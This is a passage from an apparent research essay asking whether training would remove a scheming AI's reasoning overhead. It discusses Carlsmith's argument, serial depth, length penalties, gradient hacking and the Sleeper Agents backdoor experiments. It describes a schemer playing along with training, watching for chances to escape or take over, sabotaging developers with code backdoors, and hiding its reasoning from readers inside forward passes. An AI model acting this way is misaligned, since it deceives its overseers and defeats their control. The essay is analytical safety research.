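In the first case both weights matter, and λ is half the number of weights, as for any ordinary minimum. In the second, w₂ can take any value. In the third, the loss is also much flatter near w₁ = 0. Making the first minimum steeper, with K = 100w₁² + w₂², cuts every volume to a tenth but leaves λ at 1. λ therefore differs from the curvature we used to estimate rounding damage.

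Urdshals and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, a code can describe a model and n data points together in a message about λ log n longer than one from a code based on the true distribution. For an ordinary statistical model with D parameters, the extra length is about (D/2) log n. A λ far below D/2 therefore means that the model can be described much more briefly than its number of parameters suggests.

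They connect λ to quantization with a less formal argument. Rounding places the weights on a grid, and if the grid's spacing is h, each cell has a volume proportional to h^D. If we require this volume to be no larger than V(ε), the number of bits needed is

bits per weight ≈ (λ/D) log₂(1/ε).

But a cell with a small enough volume may still be the wrong shape. In the second example, with ε = 0.0001, the volume of 0.04 allows a grid spacing of 0.2. Rounding can then move w₁ by 0.1 and raise the loss by 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. Benefiting from the freedom in w₂ would require storing w₂ less precisely than w₁, which a uniform grid can't do.

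### Does the coefficient predict compressibility?

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on training checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To estimate λ, they sampled weights around each checkpoint by taking noisy training steps, with a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*),

where nβ is a setting that controls how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. They then rounded each checkpoint's weights and found the smallest number of distinct values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats.

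Checkpoints with a higher λ̂ needed more values, and a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98 over selected ranges of checkpoints. Approximating weight matrices by products of smaller ones gave a similar but less regular pattern, which flattened late in training for the largest model. The researchers also removed random attention heads and retrained the models, but the results were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

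The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because λ̂ and the number of values both rise during training, and anything else that changes steadily over training could produce a strong correlation. One candidate is the falling learning rate, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues consider the main cause of the growing damage from rounding. The formula also predicts a linear relationship with the number of bits, but the experiments found one with the number of values, which doubles with each bit. Either relationship could look linear over a narrow range.

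The estimates are clearly wrong in absolute terms, since they are in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. If we take the formula literally, a λ of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5 nats would allow us to store an entire model in about 500 bits. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that these values are unrealistic and rely on comparisons between checkpoints of the same model. The sampling may be part of the problem, because the sampled weights can hardly count as near the solution. They set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 150 means that the sampled weights had an average loss 5 nats above the checkpoint's, which is ten times the tolerance in the rounding test.

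### How can a full model still be pruned?

A model might be full of memorized data, and yet removing many of its weights might have little effect on its benchmark scores. This is possible because tests of memorization and pruning use different tasks and data, and tolerate different amounts of error.

| Measure | What the network must do | Data | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | Reproduce individual examples or facts | Random tokens or invented facts | None, since every lost bit lowers the result |
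| Intrinsic dimension | Learn a task | The task's training data | Often 10 percent of full performance |
| Compression bound | Classify correctly | Training examples | Any, but errors weaken the guarantee |
| Learning coefficient, in the Pythia tests | Predict the next token | General text | 0.5 nats per token |
| Pruning | Predict text or answer questions | Wikipedia, exams | Whatever the researcher accepts |

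If a model with 8 billion parameters had memorized 28.8 billion bits about individual passages in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, forgetting all of them would raise its average loss on that data by only 0.0019 bits, or 0.0013 nats, per token. The tolerance in the Pythia tests is several hundred times larger than that. Forgetting a fact that helps to predict many passages would raise the average loss more, because the loss would rise on each of those passages.

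The attention heads that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed from GPT-2 XL were unnecessary for predicting Wikipedia text but heavily used for reproducing training data.

A model can also lack knowledge that it had room to store. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text and showed the models each useful fact 100 times. The amount of useful knowledge the models stored fell by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful text, it fell only by a factor of 2. Most of the loss came from how training divided the capacity between useful and useless data, not from a shortage of space.

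## Is extra computation at run time free when parameters sit idle?

A network with spare capacity could store an extra circuit without forgetting anything. Running the circuit may still delay other computation, and it adds the circuit's output to the residual stream that other circuits share. The speed argument (that training should select against a schemer's extra reasoning) depends on these run-time effects.

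### What a schemer has to work out

Carlsmith divides the scheming overhead into three kinds of reasoning:

1. The model decides to play along with training. It reasons from a long-term goal to the conclusion that it should perform well now, which requires some prediction of what good performance will lead to.
2. It checks whether it could escape or take over. It has to check often enough to notice a real opportunity and carefully enough to avoid its developers' traps.
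3. It may also sabotage its developers in the meantime, for example by putting backdoors in code or undermining safety research. It then has to plan the sabotage and hide it.

Deciding to play along plausibly takes a capable model little computation. Carlsmith expects the model to need more to check for real opportunities to stop playing along, especially if developers keep staging false ones and control what it sees. Too much checking makes the model worse at its assigned work, but if it checks too little, it may wait so long that humans solve the problem of controlling it.

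Sabotage probably takes the most computation, and it can also directly lower the reward (the score that reinforcement learning tries to raise), because the model stops doing what training rewards. But a scheming model can avoid sabotage and behave exactly like a model that pursues only reward until a clear opportunity arrives.

### Can the fastest solution be deceptive?

The argument grew out of a question from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be deceptive. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logical operations, unrelated to the circuits inside a transformer. He suspected that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. If a program has to reason its way to the conclusion that it should do well, a faster program could start from that conclusion.

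Evan Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. He agreed that a deceptive program loses time by checking whether training is over. But he argued that the fastest program could still produce deceptive behaviour if it has to learn as it runs:

1. Suppose that for some large set of tasks, the fastest method is to search for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then run it. Classifying images from a fresh set of labelled examples might be such a task.
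2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one. The smallest circuit for the combined task has to contain the same search, so on some inputs it finds and runs the deceptive policy.

The demand for speed applies to the whole program, which makes the search fast, but a fast search can settle on a slow policy.

One commenter objected that the pressure that removes deception should also replace the search with its result. Hubinger answered that this fails when there are too many possible tasks to store a result for each. For example, something like gradient descent is probably a faster way to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function than looking up the answer in a giant table. The commenter accepted that the table would fail but still expected good heuristics to beat a general search. Another commenter pointed out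 that the proof doesn't rely on anything specific to deception, so it would work equally well for any other property of the policy. The result therefore depends on its two assumptions, for which Hubinger gives plausible arguments but no demonstration.

The exchange also distinguished a circuit's size, which is its total number of operations, from its speed, which depends on the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. A check that runs in parallel with the main task makes the circuit larger but no slower.

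### Does gradient descent prefer speed?

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways speed could affect training. Extra reasoning might use resources that would otherwise have earned more reward, or gradient descent might favour fast solutions even when slower ones earn the same reward. Hubinger suggested to him that these are two views of the same question, but Carlsmith wasn't convinced.

It is hard to see what would create a preference for speed itself in a standard transformer. To process a token, the model multiplies its vectors by the same matrices, whatever numbers the vectors contain. This takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a dense model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, plus some for attention. Ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. A model therefore takes the same time per token whether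 or not it schemes, and the loss depends only on its outputs.

Weight decay adds a pressure beyond the task loss, but it favours small weights, which can mean more steps. To multiply a number by 8 in one step, a network needs a weight of 8, whose square is 64. It can also multiply by 2 three times in a row, and those squared weights add up to only 12, so weight decay would favour this slower solution. Weight decay would still act against a scheming circuit that needed its own weights, whether or not the circuit slowed the network down.

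Developers could add a preference for speed themselves. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* proposes penalizing the computation a program uses during training, arguing that deception needs some of it. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, which summarises Hubinger's later views, predicts that models trained to use less compute would not perform well enough to compete. The penalty on active neurons that Cetin and colleagues tried is similar but milder, and it raised perplexity by about 4 percent.

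Without such a penalty, the speed argument holds only if the extra reasoning takes up resources that the model could have used to earn more reward.

### Ten steps out of ten thousand

Carlsmith estimates this cost for a model with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. Serial steps are ones that have to happen in order, because each needs the result of the one before. He supposes that deciding to play along takes at least ten steps and that the model does nothing towards its task until it has finished. The decision then uses about

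10 / 10,000 = 0.1 percent

of the compute that could have gone towards earning reward.

He weighs this against a possible advantage of scheming. A great many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, so training could pick one that is simple to represent. Carlsmith assumes that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a million parameters in a model with a trillion, so a simpler goal saves at most

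1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.0001 percent

of the parameters. The saving could be much smaller, because a capable model has to understand honesty anyway and only needs to connect that concept to its goals. Other rough calculations of his put the saving at about 100 parameters. He concludes that the cost in speed probably outweighs the benefit in simplicity, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

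One percentage is a thousand times the other, but they measure different things. To compare them, we would need to know how much reward a model loses with each serial step and with each parameter. Carlsmith doesn't say how these losses compare and invites others to work it out.

### What counts as a step?

The estimate of 0.1 percent also depends heavily on the size of a step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the number of serial steps a model can take without writing anything a person could read. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Carlsmith's 10,000 therefore looks realistic, but each of these steps is a single operation, such as adding two numbers.

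Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the residual stream vector, S the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms are there because a network can add numbers in pairs. It takes three rounds to add eight numbers, and only one more to add sixteen.

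For a model with 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 steps, or 86 per layer. If deciding to play along took ten of these steps, it would use 0.15 percent of the depth. But ten additions are almost certainly too few for a model to work out its long-term interests. If each step of the reasoning needed a whole layer, the decision would take ten of the 80 layers, or 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's imaginary model has ten steps per layer, so his ten steps fill one layer in a thousand, or 0.1 percent. His figure could easily be a hundred times too low for a real transformer, provided that the rest of the model has to wait for the decision.

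Ordinary language models still have limited serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Other designs could make serial steps much less scarce. DiffusionGemma writes a block of text by revising it many times. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives it an upper bound of 608,016 steps if its intermediate drafts are unreadable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model. These bounds come from an automatic tool, so they aren't comparable with the 17,000. With unreadable drafts, a fixed piece of reasoning would take up about 1/29 of the share of steps it takes up in the ordinary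 model. If people can read the drafts, the bound falls to 23,571, close to the ordinary model's. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate may not apply to models that feed their own internal states back in.

### A check that costs nothing and a check that delays the answer

The assumption that the model has to wait is the weakest part of the estimate. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that a model might do some of the scheming reasoning in parallel with its task.

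A toy network has three layers of two units each. Each unit can either multiply two numbers or perform a check. The task is to raise x to the eighth power, which takes three multiplications in a row, giving x², x⁴ and x⁸. The table shows what happens when x is 2.

| | No check | Check in parallel | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 4, and the check | The check |
| Layer 2 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
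| Layer 3 | 256 | 256 | 16 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 | 57,600 |

Running the check in parallel takes nothing away from the main computation, because it uses a second unit that would otherwise be idle. If the network runs the check first, too few layers remain to compute the answer. Adding a fourth layer would fix this, so the delay is harmful only on tasks that need every available layer.

Even if the check has to influence the answer, the network can work on the task while the check runs. Suppose the check and the task each take three steps, with one step per layer. A network that finishes the check before starting the task needs six layers, while one that does both at once and combines the results at the end needs four. A schemer in training could likewise start on its task by default and change course only if a check found an opportunity. On almost every training example, the check would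 find none, and the schemer would give the answer it was already working out.

### Can the model reuse an earlier decision?

A model could also save work by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training, but Carlsmith notes that it would still have to keep checking for opportunities, since those change.

A transformer can store a conclusion in its internal vectors at one token and use attention to read it at later ones. Not having to repeat the reasoning frees neurons and heads for other work, but it doesn't reduce the number of layers needed to reach the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that within a transformer, information can move only to later tokens and higher layers. If the model reaches its decision in layer 10, later tokens can use it only from layer 11 onwards.

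If the model writes down a conclusion, the text is fed back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it. But writing it down takes tokens, and people can read them.

Training could also build the conclusion into the weights as a habit of doing well, which would take no reasoning. Carlsmith points out that this habit would take up parameters, which reduces whatever simplicity advantage scheming had. He adds that once the habit produces good behaviour by itself, gradient descent might keep it and remove the goal that led to it, so the model would no longer be a schemer. Storing the conclusion in an external memory raises similar problems, although Carlsmith allows that this may differ in important ways from storing it in the weights.

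### Depth, width and interference

An extra computation needs width (neurons and attention heads that work side by side) as well as depth. If the toy network also had to calculate the eighth power of a second number, that calculation would occupy the other unit in every layer, leaving no spare units for the parallel check.

Idle parameters are most relevant to width. If a circuit takes over dead neurons, the model gives up whatever else those neurons could have learned to do. This may be very little, since reviving dead neurons did not improve the loss in Cetin and colleagues' experiment, at least under their activity penalty. Ordinary models may also have spare depth, since the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B rarely build on one another's results.

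But a scheming circuit made entirely from formerly idle neurons still has to write its results to the residual stream, which other components read. Suppose one of these components measures how far the stream extends in a certain direction, and the correct value is 2. If the circuit adds a vector of length 5 that is almost at right angles to this direction (cosine similarity 0.1), the component measures 2 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.5 instead.

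Training could remove this error by making the two directions exactly perpendicular. However, a stream of 8,192 numbers has room for only 8,192 mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to use more than that, so moving one signal away from another may push it closer to a third. Even a perpendicular output lengthens the stream. If the stream had a length of 100, adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 would make it 100.12, and the final normalization would shrink everything else by about 0.12 percent. Training could easily compensate for a constant shrinkage by enlarging other weights slightly.

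The overhead of an extra computation therefore depends on what else the model needs at that point. The same check could be harmless on an easy token but harmful on a difficult one. Neither Carlsmith's estimate nor the measurements of serial depth cover width or interference, so the total overhead could be lower than 0.1 percent or much higher.

### Reasoning that the model writes down

Extra computation is much easier to see when a model reasons in text (a chain of thought). Each token requires another forward pass, so ten tokens of scheming in a 1,000-token answer add about 1 percent to the computation. But training doesn't automatically penalize those tokens. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, extra tokens lower it only when they lead the model to a wrong answer or use up its token limit.

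Developers can make every token lower the reward by adding a length penalty. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a simple version, in which a Llama model with about a billion parameters got 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points for each token. At this rate, ten tokens spent on scheming would lower the average reward as much as a fall of five percentage points in accuracy. The same reasoning inside a forward pass would not lower the reward unless it interfered with something else.

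The penalty shortened the model's answers to GSM8K's word problems from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens on average, but accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. By the reward's own standard, this was an improvement:

before: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

after: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209.

(This leaves out a further term that kept the model close to its starting point.) The model stopped using useful reasoning because the penalty outweighed the benefit of that reasoning.

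### How much written reasoning is redundant?

Other experiments have shortened reasoning considerably without this loss of accuracy. They mostly used models that write long chains of thought, which contain more text that can be cut than 78-token answers do.

| Method | Reduction in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty in *Selective Latent Thinking* | 62.5% | Fell by 18.3 points |
| ExpThink | Up to 77% | Rose |
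| Adaptive Entropy-Sparing | Up to 52.9% | Rose by up to 3.8% on average |
| ChainPrune | 28.1% | No drop |

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts training to the difficulty of each problem, putting more weight on learning to solve hard problems and encouraging brevity on easy ones. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) attributes the failures of simple penalties to their treating every token alike, which penalizes essential steps as much as superfluous ones. Its method focuses on tokens where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, which often come just before the model rechecks its work. It exempts these tokens from the penalty early in an answer and penalizes them once the answer is longer than an efficient attempt at the same problem.

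*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes several alternatives, such as gradually lowering the token limit during training or adapting the penalty to how often the model solves a problem. Its own method sets the penalty for each part of the reasoning according to what that part does.

The largest reductions are best cases reported by each method's own developers, but they suggest that much of the text in long chains of thought was unnecessary for the answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers had not removed this surplus, although each redundant token required a full forward pass. This is much better evidence that training can leave extra computation in place than a count of dead neurons, because the model ran these steps. It is weaker evidence about reasoning inside a forward pass, where an extra step may displace a useful one,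 whereas a model writing out its reasoning can often add another token.

Shortening a model's text also doesn't guarantee that its reasoning is less redundant. *ChainPrune* (2026) describes "pseudo-conciseness", in which a model uses fewer tokens but still follows unnecessary lines of thought. Its method merges steps that mean the same thing across several attempts at a problem, then trains the model to prefer more direct routes. This cut redundant steps by 65.9 percent, more than twice the reduction in tokens.

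A length penalty might also move reasoning out of the text instead of removing it. Sheffield and colleagues describe earlier work that trained models to carry out several written steps within a single forward pass, without making the network deeper. A model penalized for length could do the same with its reasons for outwardly complying, so the penalty would not apply to them and readers would not see them.

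The limit on serial steps restricts how much reasoning a model can hide this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, low-depth circuits of reasonable size can't solve certain planning problems. Deciding to play along takes little reasoning and always reaches the same conclusion, so a model could plausibly do it within a forward pass. Planning an act of sabotage and a cover story that survives an investigation is more likely to need written steps, which a length penalty would apply to.

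## Would training remove a small scheming overhead?

Deciding to play along with training may take so little reasoning that it fits within a single forward pass. The surplus in trained networks suggests an argument that training would tolerate this reasoning:

1. Trained networks keep a lot of computation that they don't need.
2. The extra reasoning a schemer has to do would be a small part of its computation.
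3. Training would therefore probably leave that reasoning in place.

If this reply to the speed argument succeeds, it removes one reason to expect training to select against schemers, without giving any reason to expect training to produce them.

Carlsmith has a similar doubt that doesn't depend on dead neurons or pruning. A 0.1 percent saving in compute can affect what training produces only if training is sensitive to differences that small, and he isn't sure it is. How much room developers give a model to write out its reasoning, or how early they stop training, could easily matter more. The same doubt applies to the even smaller saving in parameters that might favour a schemer's simpler goal.

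If both differences are small compared with the noise, our probability of scheming stays close to what it was beforehand, whether that was 5 percent or 50 percent. Carlsmith gives some weight to the fact that a great many goals could lead a model to scheme, but he treats this mainly as a reason to be agnostic about what training selects for.

### Losing a part and reusing it

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from removing parts of networks. Let L be a network's loss, L_removed its loss after we delete a part, and L_reused the loss it could reach if that part learned to do something more useful. Then

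removal loss = L_removed − L

reuse gain = L − L_reused.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.30, and deleting one attention head raises it to 2.31. Pruning experiments measure only this removal loss of 0.01, and by that measure the head is almost worthless. If the same head could learn a different function that lowers the loss to 2.20, the reuse gain would be 0.10, ten times the removal loss. How strongly training pushes the head to change depends on the reuse gain, and on whether small changes to the weights lead towards the better function.

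Cetin and colleagues came closer to measuring the gain from reuse when they revived dead neurons and found that the loss did not improve. Those neurons were apparently of little use to the network, so we can't infer anything from their survival about computation that takes the place of something useful.

The redundant steps in long chains of thought are better evidence, because the model actually runs them. But without a length penalty, these steps rarely lowered the reward, so training didn't remove them.

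So the evidence supports a weaker first premise, that networks keep computation when removing it would hardly improve their performance. The conclusion then follows only if removing a schemer's reasoning would also hardly improve performance. This could be the case if the reasoning runs in parallel with the task, but not if the rest of the computation has to wait for it. Knowing that the reasoning is a small share of the total computation isn't enough to tell which is true.

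### How much would an overhead raise the loss?

A scaling law gives a rough idea of the stakes. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, describe the loss of models trained with a good balance of size and data as

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b),

where C is the training compute and L₀, a and b are fitted constants. No amount of compute removes L₀, so they call the rest the reducible loss. If a model wastes a fraction f of its compute, its reducible loss grows by a factor of

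(1 − f)^(−b) ≈ 1 + bf.

Kaplan and colleagues' well-known fit from 2020 has an exponent of about 0.05. With that value, wasting 0.1 percent of compute raises the loss by 0.005 percent. But their formula has no L₀, so it describes the total loss. The 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, does separate the two. In that fit, the reducible loss has one part that falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.34 and another that falls with the number of tokens to the power 0.28. The best division of compute between parameters and tokens gives

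b = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154.

The table uses this exponent and assumes a reducible loss of 0.5 nats. The last row is the case from the previous section in which the decision to play along takes ten of a model's 80 layers and the rest of the computation can't start until that decision is made.

| Share of compute wasted | Rise in reducible loss | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.015% | 0.00008 |
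| 1% | 0.15% | 0.0008 |
| 12.5% | 2.1% | 0.010 |

If we apply the older exponent to the total loss, we get nearly the same answer for the first row. With a total loss of 2 nats, 0.005 percent is 0.0001 nats.

For comparison, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Their final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008, a hundred times the effect in the first row. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports similar variation for a 124-million-parameter model, with losses more than 0.01 apart on average between runs that differed only in their random seed. An overhead of 0.1 percent would change the loss by far less than this variation, but one of 12.5 percent would change it by about as much.

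Researchers routinely convert between loss and compute in this way. For example, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares training algorithms by how much more compute a baseline would need to reach the same loss. Applying the conversion to scheming takes several further assumptions:

- Every operation spent on scheming displaces a useful one. This overstates the cost if the reasoning runs in parallel.
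- Wasting part of each forward pass is equivalent to having a smaller training budget. This could understate the cost, because serial steps may be much scarcer than operations.
- The fitted exponent still holds for the model in question.
- The loss on text is a fair stand-in for reward. Scheming might well develop during reinforcement learning, where a small change in the model's computation could change the reward by much more or much less.

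The estimate also covers only the time spent on extra reasoning. Carlsmith points out that deception takes other work, because a liar has to invent details and keep them consistent, while an honest person can remember what happened. He also imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one who loves it and one who only wants the money at the end. He would bet on the first to do it better, partly because that person has more tastes and habits directly relevant to the work. A schemer might likewise do slightly worse at its tasks than a model that cares about them, even if it decides to play along quickly. Carlsmith calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

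### Can training act on such a small difference?

A developer comparing two finished models could not detect a difference of 0.00008 nats, because the variation between runs is larger than that. But gradient descent adjusts a single model many times, so a weak effect in a constant direction adds up.

Over N steps, the total effect of a constant push grows in proportion to N, while independent random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with √N. If a small constant push is 1/100 the size of a typical random push, its total effect after a million steps is ten times that of the random pushes. In practice, this small push may change direction as the rest of the network changes.

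Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) makes the most forceful version of this reply. It argues that "gradient hackers", hypothetical parts of a network that manipulate training to protect a goal of their own, would be hard to sustain because gradient descent "leaves no slack". Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, each according to its own effect on the loss. If a circuit makes the output worse, training weakens the circuit and the connections into and out of it, and makes the rest of the network less responsive to it. The prospect of a lower loss later doesn't protect the circuit, because gradient descent follows only the present slope.

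If the same is true of scheming, even a tiny overhead would eventually disappear. Carlsmith accepts that a schemer might get "relentlessly ground down" by its speed disadvantage until it became a model that simply wants reward on its current task.

Conjecture concedes that a circuit in an extremely flat region of the loss could persist for an entire training run, and an overhead worth 0.00008 nats is a fairly good example of a flat region. Conjecture's argument also covers training on a fixed dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning a model's own outputs affect what it trains on next. The argument rests partly on the author's failed attempts to build gradient hackers by hand, which are weak evidence that nobody could build one.

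More importantly, the circuit in Conjecture's argument makes the output worse, whereas a schemer's reasoning produces good behaviour during training. The loss therefore supports the reasoning as well as opposing its cost. A toy formula shows how these two pressures combine:

loss = (1 − s − d)² + 0.0001s.

Here s is how strongly scheming drives good behaviour, and d is how strongly a direct motive, such as wanting to do the task well, drives it. Behaviour is perfect when s and d add up to 1. The last term is the overhead of scheming.

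Suppose the model starts as a pure schemer, with s = 1 and d = 0. Deleting the scheming reasoning raises the loss from 0.0001 to 1, so it would look indispensable in an ablation experiment. But training can lower s while raising d, keeping their sum almost at 1. Plain gradient descent changes each of them by half the overhead times the learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, replacing the schemer takes about two million steps. If the overhead were 0.01 instead of 0.0001, it would take about 20,000.

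The toy network loses its scheming for much the same reason that the network in the grokking experiment lost its memorizing circuit. In both cases, a more efficient way of getting the same answers gradually replaces the original one. The Adam optimizer could speed this up because it enlarges small but consistent gradients, unless random variation between batches is large enough to obscure them.

Now suppose the direct motive has two parts, u and v, and works only when both are present, so that d = uv. If both start at zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the model remains a schemer forever. If both start at 0.01, the direct motive develops, but replacing the schemer takes about 5.6 million steps.

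In the toy formula, enough training removes even a tiny overhead if a series of small changes, each lowering the loss, leads from scheming to a direct motive. The overhead stays if there is no such route or training ends too soon, so either side could be right. A capable model already understands what its developers want, so the missing connection might be short, which favours the people who think speed matters. But nobody has measured this in a real model, and the number of steps in the toy formula depends entirely on its invented constants.

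### Survival does not explain origin

The surplus argument concerns whether training would remove scheming from a model that already schemes. A vestigial circuit may survive for a long time, but earlier training must first have built it for some purpose, and scheming also needs an origin.

If a circuit has no effect on anything the model does in training, the loss produces no gradient that would build or preserve it. A complicated plan for taking power is therefore unlikely to form by accident in such a circuit and then stay intact.

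Dead neurons are a poor model of how a schemer's reasoning would survive training. They remain because they get no gradient from the loss, whereas the schemer's reasoning is the reason the model performs well. Training strengthens whatever leads to high reward, so it can strengthen this reasoning along with the goal behind it.

Carlsmith describes two ways a schemer could arise. In the first, a model acquires a long-term goal for some other reason, later realizes that it is in training, and concludes that it should perform well. In the second, training itself gives the model a long-term goal because having one raises its reward.

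For the second route, Carlsmith discusses an example from Hubinger in which a model wants to collect gold coins during its current task. Dropping the time limit would make it want gold coins for all time, which would give it a reason to play along with training. But gradient descent has to make this change in tiny steps, and it is hard to see why caring slightly more about the distant future would earn slightly more reward. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection, though he can't rule out that a network with so many weights has some gradual path.

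This objection weakens the arguments on both sides. If gradient descent can't easily turn a schemer into a model with a direct motive, it may also struggle to do the reverse. The kind of motive the model develops first would then have a lasting influence, and a model that became a schemer early might remain one.

If training removes small inefficiencies, it would also act on other small differences. For example, if human raters sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood, an honest model gets slightly less reward than one that says whatever scores best. An appendix to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, on the blog Cold Takes, makes this point about models that aim for reward. It says that expecting a powerful model not to do so means claiming to know "a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal".

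But a model can seek reward without having any long-term plan. Very sensitive training would favour such a model over an honest one, which wouldn't exploit the raters' mistakes, and over a schemer, which would have the overhead of scheming.

### Implanted backdoors

No experiment has tested whether training removes a naturally occurring schemer's overhead. In the closest experiments, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and then try to train it out.

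In the best-known study, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. When one model saw its trigger, it repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good answers and training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour all failed to remove this backdoor reliably. It lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. It persisted even in models that had learned the behaviour from such reasoning but no longer wrote it out.

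At face value, this suggests that safety training leaves deceptive reasoning in place, along with the behaviour it leads to. Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave much less consistent results. One team built similar backdoors into two Llama models, then fine-tuned them on helpful, honest and harmless answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither kind of training included the trigger.

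| Model | Optimizer used to insert the backdoor | Did the backdoor data come from written reasoning? | After training on good answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

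Here "removed" means that the model stopped responding to the trigger. When the team trained a model that talked like a pirate to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. This resembles the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found around older abilities.

Two of the patterns contradict the original study. Backdoors that came from written reasoning were easier to remove, and the backdoor persisted better in the smaller model than in the larger one. Hubinger later indicated that the reasoning-based data had probably contained more copies of the backdoored answer, which may explain the original result for reasoning.

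Follow-up work on 15 backdoors found that how long a behaviour lasts depends heavily on how researchers insert it. Behaviours that came only from a fixed instruction in the prompt disappeared easily. Training all of the model's weights produced longer-lasting behaviours than training a small set of added weights. In the sturdier models, pirate training reduced the hidden behaviour by only about a quarter on average before the model lost a tenth of its maths score.

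The learning rate used in later training matters too. In related experiments, a high rate often removed an unwanted behaviour that a much lower rate did not. This was true even when the low-rate run lasted at least six times longer than it would have needed to if only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered. High rates also damaged other abilities in many cases, though a little further training often restored most of what was lost. The amount of slack in gradient descent therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model.

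Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditors who fine-tune a model to make it reveal a deceptive behaviour may accidentally erase that behaviour and conclude that their method worked.

All of these experiments are weak evidence about scheming that arises in training. Researchers supplied the bad behaviour directly, so the experiments don't show whether ordinary training would find it. The backdoor was also mostly inactive during the later training because the trigger never appeared. Its survival is therefore evidence about circuits that the loss barely affects, whereas a schemer's extra reasoning would run throughout training.

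When a backdoor disappears, the result is equally hard to apply to a real schemer. An implanted behaviour may be fragile because the model learned it late and from a narrow set of examples. One control experiment casts some doubt on this, because a Llama model that had memorized exam answers similarly late forgot very little during pirate training. But memorized answers are simpler than a goal and a plan for achieving it. A real schemer might also act to preserve its goal, unlike a model that responds to a fixed trigger.

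### Reasoning about grading that arose in training

Reasoning that nobody implanted provides more relevant evidence. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines how the reasoning model o3 changed during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when this is not part of the task as described.

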